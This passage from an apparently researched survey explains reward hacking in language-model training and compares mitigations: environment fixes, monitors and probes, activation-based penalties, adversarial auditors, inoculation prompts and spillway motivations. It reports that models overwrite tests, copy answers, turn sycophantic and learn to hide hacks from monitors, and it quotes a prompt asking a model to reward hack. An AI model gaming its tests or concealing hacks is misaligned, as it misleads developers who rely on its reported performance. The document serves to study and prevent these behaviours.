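Reward alone cannot distinguish an exploit from an ingenious solution, so a limit tight enough to exclude one may also exclude the other. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. Relying on a mentor who would never play it, or penalizing departures from human play, would probably exclude it too. Excluding it would have no benefit in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be wrong, however, the same limits also exclude exploits that no one could have predicted.

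One reply is that much of the lost performance was only proxy reward. In the traffic simulation, the agent without a penalty raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps, and its true reward was 25 times worse than the base policy's. The agents with a penalty earned less proxy reward but did better at the actual task.

Limited agents can also outdo the people who guide them. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who tosses a coin to choose between two actions, although one yields twice the reward of the other. Their agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time, yet if it is sufficiently pessimistic, it will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take. MONA allows somewhat more improvement, because judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. An overseer could recognize more good plans by consulting a team of experts or a prediction market,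 but traders might also reward a hack that they expect to succeed.

Farquhar and colleagues therefore argue that whether to use MONA should depend on the stakes. In January 2025 they advised against using it on the systems of that time, because developers could still detect and patch their hacks. That advice came before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and it is less convincing for agents that can do serious harm before anyone notices.

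Both value reinforcement learning and planning with the current reward function avoid most of this trade-off. They remove the incentive to interfere with the reward and leave the agent free to find new ways of earning it. But neither would have stopped the CoastRunners boat, because the game's score was working as designed.

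## Changing how language models are trained

Developers of language models can also keep the standard learning algorithm and change the training environment, the prompt, or the reward for rollouts that look like hacks. Some of these changes make hacks harder to discover, and others remove the reward for hacks the model finds. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward in place and is meant to limit what the model learns from it.

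### Repairing the environment and the data

A model cannot discover a hack or learn from one if no loophole remains. Thaman tested four ordinary precautions, separately and together, on the 13 finished models in the benchmark.

| Precaution | Hacking rate |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Randomize file names or intermediate values | 5.2% |
| Verify that the model did each step | 4.4% |
| Remove files the task does not require | 4.1% |
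| Run the grader outside the model's workspace, with strict checks on the output format | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

If each precaution had removed the same share of hacks whether or not the others were in place, combining them would have left about 1.3 percent. The actual share was lower, perhaps because a model can switch to another shortcut when one is closed, as long as any remain open.

The models completed 83.2 percent of tasks before the changes and 82.8 percent after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The first figure includes correct answers that models had copied, so after the changes they probably did some of the work they would otherwise have skipped. In the log-searching task, o3 solved the problem properly once the file of precomputed answers was gone.

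The test involved no training, so it measures only how much the precautions reduced the opportunity to hack. The precautions also cover only weaknesses that a designer can foresee, and Thaman expects smaller gains as models find subtler exploits.

Developers can also remove cheating answers from the examples a model imitates before reinforcement learning. Removing them from Khalifa and colleagues' fine-tuning data kept cheating near zero and let the true reward rise to about 0.78. Filtering a fixed dataset once takes less work than checking every rollout, but it cannot help with a model that finds the cheat on its own, as two of their eight models did.

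### Keeping honest work rewarding

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang let two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, overwrite the tests for their coding problems. Both tried this from the first steps of training but usually failed because their own solutions could not pass the replacement tests they wrote. After about ten steps, they switched to honest solutions. Few of these worked, and at around step 25 the models went back to overwriting the tests, this time with print statements that could not fail.

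Phi-4-mini kept solving easier problems honestly, while the weaker Llama model went back to hacking. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 brought the hacking back sooner in both models. Because the problems were the same each time, this is good evidence that a shortage of reward from honest solutions drives the return to hacking, rather than some other feature of hard problems.

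Easier problems and the SimHack orderings that delayed hacking both work by giving honest solutions more of the training signal. Neither changes the loophole or its reward, so a model that runs out of problems it can solve may still start hacking.

### Penalizing or discarding flagged rollouts

A monitor can check each rollout before the model learns from it. If the monitor flags a rollout, the training code can discard it or subtract points from its reward. Wong and colleagues compared two kinds of monitor in their coding environment: a larger language model acting as a judge, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal activations.

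Whether a penalty makes honest work the better option depends on the monitor's accuracy and on the difficulty of the problems. Code that merely compiles earns 0.5 points, passing the tests adds 3, and in the standard version a flag subtracts 3. Suppose honest attempts succeed with probability s, hacks always pass the tests, and the monitor is wrong about a share e of rollouts of either kind. The average rewards are then

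honest attempt = 0.5 + 3s − 3e

hack = 0.5 + 3e

Honest work earns more reward on average only if the monitor's error rate, e, is less than half the model's solve rate, s. Wong and colleagues give the example of a model that solves 35 percent of its problems, roughly the solve rate at which hacking rose sharply, and a monitor that is right 90 percent of the time. An honest attempt then earns an average reward of 1.25, and a hack earns 0.8. With a monitor that is right 70 percent of the time, the figures would be 0.65 and 1.4. If the model could solve only one problem in ten, the monitor would have to be right more than 95 percent of the time. The monitor can therefore be less accurate when problems are easier, and Wong and colleagues found less hacking on easier problems in both monitored and unmonitored runs.

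With the first monitors, most runs still ended in hacking, and the trained models solved about as many test problems as the untrained one. Simulated monitors that made random errors did as well as the real ones or better, even at 70 or 90 percent accuracy, although the real monitors had been at least as accurate before training. Penalizing detected hacks can teach a model to hide them.

Models trained with GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, solved 19.4 percent of test problems, compared with 12.7 percent for those trained with Qwen3-235B, even though several judges performed about equally well on a fixed set of examples. Small penalties did not curb hacking, while the largest ones, which were scaled to the monitor's suspicion score, led 40 percent of runs to collapse and give almost only wrong answers.

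Discarding a flagged rollout is milder and less thorough than penalizing it. A penalized hack earns no more than an honest failure, so it gets a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group succeeds, and the model learns to avoid it. Discarding the rollout neither encourages nor discourages the hack, and related habits can still grow, such as replacing the tests even when the solution is correct.

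Wong and colleagues then tried an improved design in two other environments, with more sensitive monitors and easier problems. They also used a stronger judge, and they discarded the responses the probe flagged instead of penalizing them. In the first environment, a patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The model earns 1 point for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who is wrong. Without a monitor, the model learned to agree with the patient too often, although correct answers earned more. The judge lowered the rate of such agreement by 23.2 percentage points and the probe by 22.4, both to about the level of a model trained without the loophole. The judge did not affect the model's performance, but the probe reduced it by 1.2 points.

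The second environment rewards short biographies for the number of facts they contain as well as for accuracy, and the model learned to invent facts. Here the judge cut hacking by 86.2 points, while the probe cut it by only 9. The probe caught 68 percent of the hacks in its training data but only about 30 percent of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, an earlier version of this research, reported that the best interventions matched training without a loophole. After testing more environments and doing more runs, Wong and colleagues concluded that no intervention removed hacking completely without reducing performance somewhat. The judge in the medical environment came close, but the intended behaviour in that environment already earned more reward than the hack.

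### Using the model's own activations

A judge needs some description of what a hack looks like. Wu and Tang's method, Advantage Modification, instead uses a general sign of shortcut-taking in the model's activations. They wrote pairs of sentences about everyday situations that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, such as closing customer complaints without fixing anything. The average difference between the model's activations on the two sentences, across 60 pairs, gives a "shortcut direction", and a rollout scores highly if its activations point in that direction.

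Let z be the number of standard deviations by which a rollout's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. If z is above zero, the more effective version of the method changes the reward before GRPO calculates advantages:

new reward = reward × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here α sets the strength of the penalty, and σ(z) rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. For a successful hack worth 3.5 points with z = 1, σ(z) is about 0.73. Its reward falls to 0.94 points with α = 1, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, and to −1.62 with α = 2. This probably explains why raising α from 1 to 2 cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0 to 24.9 percent.

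The table shows hacking rates on test problems when the loophole is open, and the share of problems solved when it is closed. Advantage Modification uses α = 2. "Blocked direction" means removing the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its training answers.

| Training | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
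| Loophole, no intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Loophole, blocked direction | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Loophole, judge penalty | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Loophole, Advantage Modification | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |
| No loophole | 2.5% | 15.2% | 1.9% | 6.8% |

Advantage Modification recovered roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the ability to solve problems honestly that these models had lost because of the loophole, while the judge penalty recovered about half. On Qwen3-4B, Advantage Modification lowered hacking from 79.0 to 18.1 percent and raised the share of problems solved from 11.5 to 20.1 percent. The models still discovered the hack and kept using it far more often than models trained without the loophole.

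At α = 2, the formula also removes the reward for any honest solution with an above-average shortcut score. When there was no loophole, Phi-4-mini still solved 15.0 percent of problems with the method, compared with 15.2 percent without it. The sentence pairs contain no code, so the same direction might also help detect other kinds of hacks, but Wu and Tang tried it only on rewritten tests.

### Training an adversary to search first

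Exploration can also help designers if a separate model looks for exploits before the real training starts. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a system for training with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer.

First, a language model called the Hacker learns to get high scores from the fixed reward model. A classifier called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from good answers. The Hacker also gets a higher reward when the Auditor classifies an exploit as a good answer, so each has to keep improving. The training code stores the exploits that the Auditor missed and trains the Auditor on them again, so that it does not forget old exploits while learning new ones.

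The Auditor then stays fixed while another model goes through reinforcement learning. If A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, that model receives

reward × A^γ

On a test set of high-scoring answers, the reward model gave nearly the same average score to good answers (0.91) and exploits (0.89). The Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for good answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79 percent of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 keeps 4 percent.

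Beigi and colleagues tested the method on coding problems, where a model could cheat the tests, and on sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user disagrees. These are their results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Training | Cheated on tests | Problems solved | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 3.8% | 31.6% | 34.1% | 44.8 |
| Ordinary reward model | 56.9% | 37.1% | 67.6% | 79.2 |
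| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits | 32.3% | 36.8% | 43.1% | 70.4 |
| Reward adjusted by the Auditor | 18.4% | 38.4% | 36.4% | 78.6 |

Retraining the reward model on the same exploits achieved about 64 percent of the Auditor's reduction in cheating and 79 percent of its reduction in sycophancy, so the Hacker's examples were useful even without the Auditor. But retraining lowered the helpfulness score by 8.8 points, while the Auditor kept almost all the gain in helpfulness and slightly improved honest coding. The Auditor reduces the reinforcement of exploits, but the trained model can still discover one and receive some reward for it.

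The protection depends on which exploits the Hacker finds. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced cheating on code from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, while one trained on code reduced it to 19.6 percent. The method also needs a fixed reward model whose activations developers can read, so it doesn't work when the reward comes from a program that simply runs tests. The Hacker itself is unsuitable for release. After learning to cheat on code, it was sycophantic in 58.7 percent of cases, up from 36.2 percent, although nothing had rewarded it for sycophancy.

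### Telling the model not to hack

A prompt that forbids the hack is easy to write, but in Prime Intellect's experiments with small models, hacking became frequent sooner when the prompt told the model not to write about metals. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals made the secret word "silver" more likely despite the "do not", which would have raised the hack's base rate. Answers containing "silver" still earned the hidden bonus, so training taught the model to disregard the instruction.

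Prime Intellect calls this a possible mechanism. It did not report how often "silver" appeared under each prompt before training, which would have tested the mechanism directly. The result covers one word, one writing task and two Llama models, and the head start shrank from 23 steps in the 1-billion-parameter model to 13 in the 3-billion one. A third prompt, which allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, sped up hacking in the smaller model, but under it the larger model did not start hacking within 100 steps. Because the differences are so inconsistent, the exact step counts deserve little weight.

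The prompt also excluded a subject rather than forbidding cheating, and nothing indicated to the model that a word from that subject earned a bonus. Telling a coding model not to replace its tests is a clearer instruction, and a larger model may follow it better. But such an instruction helped only slightly when METR tested an already trained model, and Golechha and colleagues' models mostly learned to hack even though the prompt described the hacks and forbade them. A prohibition can reveal a loophole to a model, and if hacking still earns the reward, training reinforces it despite the prohibition.

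### Asking for the hack during training

In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in its training prompt that hacking is acceptable or even wanted, then remove that text before anyone uses the model. In one prompt, Jose and Stastny told the model that the training run was meant to test environments for weaknesses and added, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity".

Prompts that ask for the hack are meant to make the model associate hacking with the request. When the model hacks despite an ordinary prompt, training strengthens a habit of cheating unasked. When the prompt asks for the hack, hacking is following instructions, so the model should be less likely to cheat, or to behave badly in other ways, once the request is gone. In Anthropic's study of hacking in its production environments, such prompts reduced the spread from hacking to wider misbehaviour. The approval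 apparently has to be in the prompt. Jose and Stastny tried to instil it beforehand, with documents that presented hacking as useful, but this did not protect the model in the same way.

The method may also work because GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of rollouts. If the prompt makes every rollout in a group hack successfully, the rewards are equal and the group provides no learning signal. So although inoculation makes the model much more likely to discover hacks, training reinforces them less.

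In Khalifa and colleagues' number puzzles, penalties, prompts and filtered data all kept hacking below 20 percent, and the prompt-based methods reduced it faster than penalties did. With inoculation, hacking nearly disappeared once the prompt was removed. The effect on honest work was less encouraging, because the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered, whereas with penalties it recovered and kept rising. In an earlier version of Wong and colleagues' coding experiment, some models trained with inoculation rarely hacked without the prompt, while others did so almost all the time.

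*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that keeps the connection between reward and behaviour but labels it by stating in the prompt what kind of evaluation the model will face. After training, the developer names a stricter evaluation than was available during training. The paper's two experiments are small and intended only to show that such labels can steer a model.

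### A harmless outlet for reward-seeking

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* describes another way to make a model behave differently in use than in training. The name comes from the channel that safely releases excess water from a dam. The aim is to give the model a motive to do what people ask and a Mild, easily satisfied motive to get a high score. In training, the second motive may lead the model to hack when honest work fails. In use, the prompt states that the model's score is already 1 whatever it does, which should leave only the first motive to act on.

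The researchers first trained Llama-3.3-70B on documents about a fictional AI system with this character, and then on worked examples, taken from 200 coding problems, in which it reasons about its score and decides to hack. Next, they trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that each had one incorrect test. A correct program always failed, but the prompt listed the tests, so the model could pass by copying the expected answers into its program.

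| Preparation | Hacking on new problems, with the prompt for normal use |
|---|---|
| Spillway documents and worked examples | About 10% |
| Spillway documents only | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt that names the hack | About 0% |

The comparison gives the spillway method an advantage, because the inoculated models had no special training before reinforcement learning. The prompt that names the hack worked best, but a developer who already knows about the hack could usually detect and penalize it instead.

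In most of these runs, a model hacked less in use if it had less hacking left to learn during training. The worked examples had already taught the spillway model to hack about 40 percent of the time under the training prompt and almost never under the other prompt. Models trained with inoculation prompts that name the hack also start with less hacking left to learn. Six of the 95 runs clearly broke this pattern, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

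The method does nothing to prevent the model from discovering hacks. Adding descriptions of the hacks to the documents made the model find them sooner, and under the training prompt it hacked even on simple problems whose tests were correct. A model that did this in ordinary training would miss many chances to learn honest solutions. The experiment could not measure this effect, because none of its training problems rewarded an honest solution. The worked examples also used the same kind of hack that reinforcement learning later rewarded, so it is unknown whether the method would work against a hack its designers had not foreseen.
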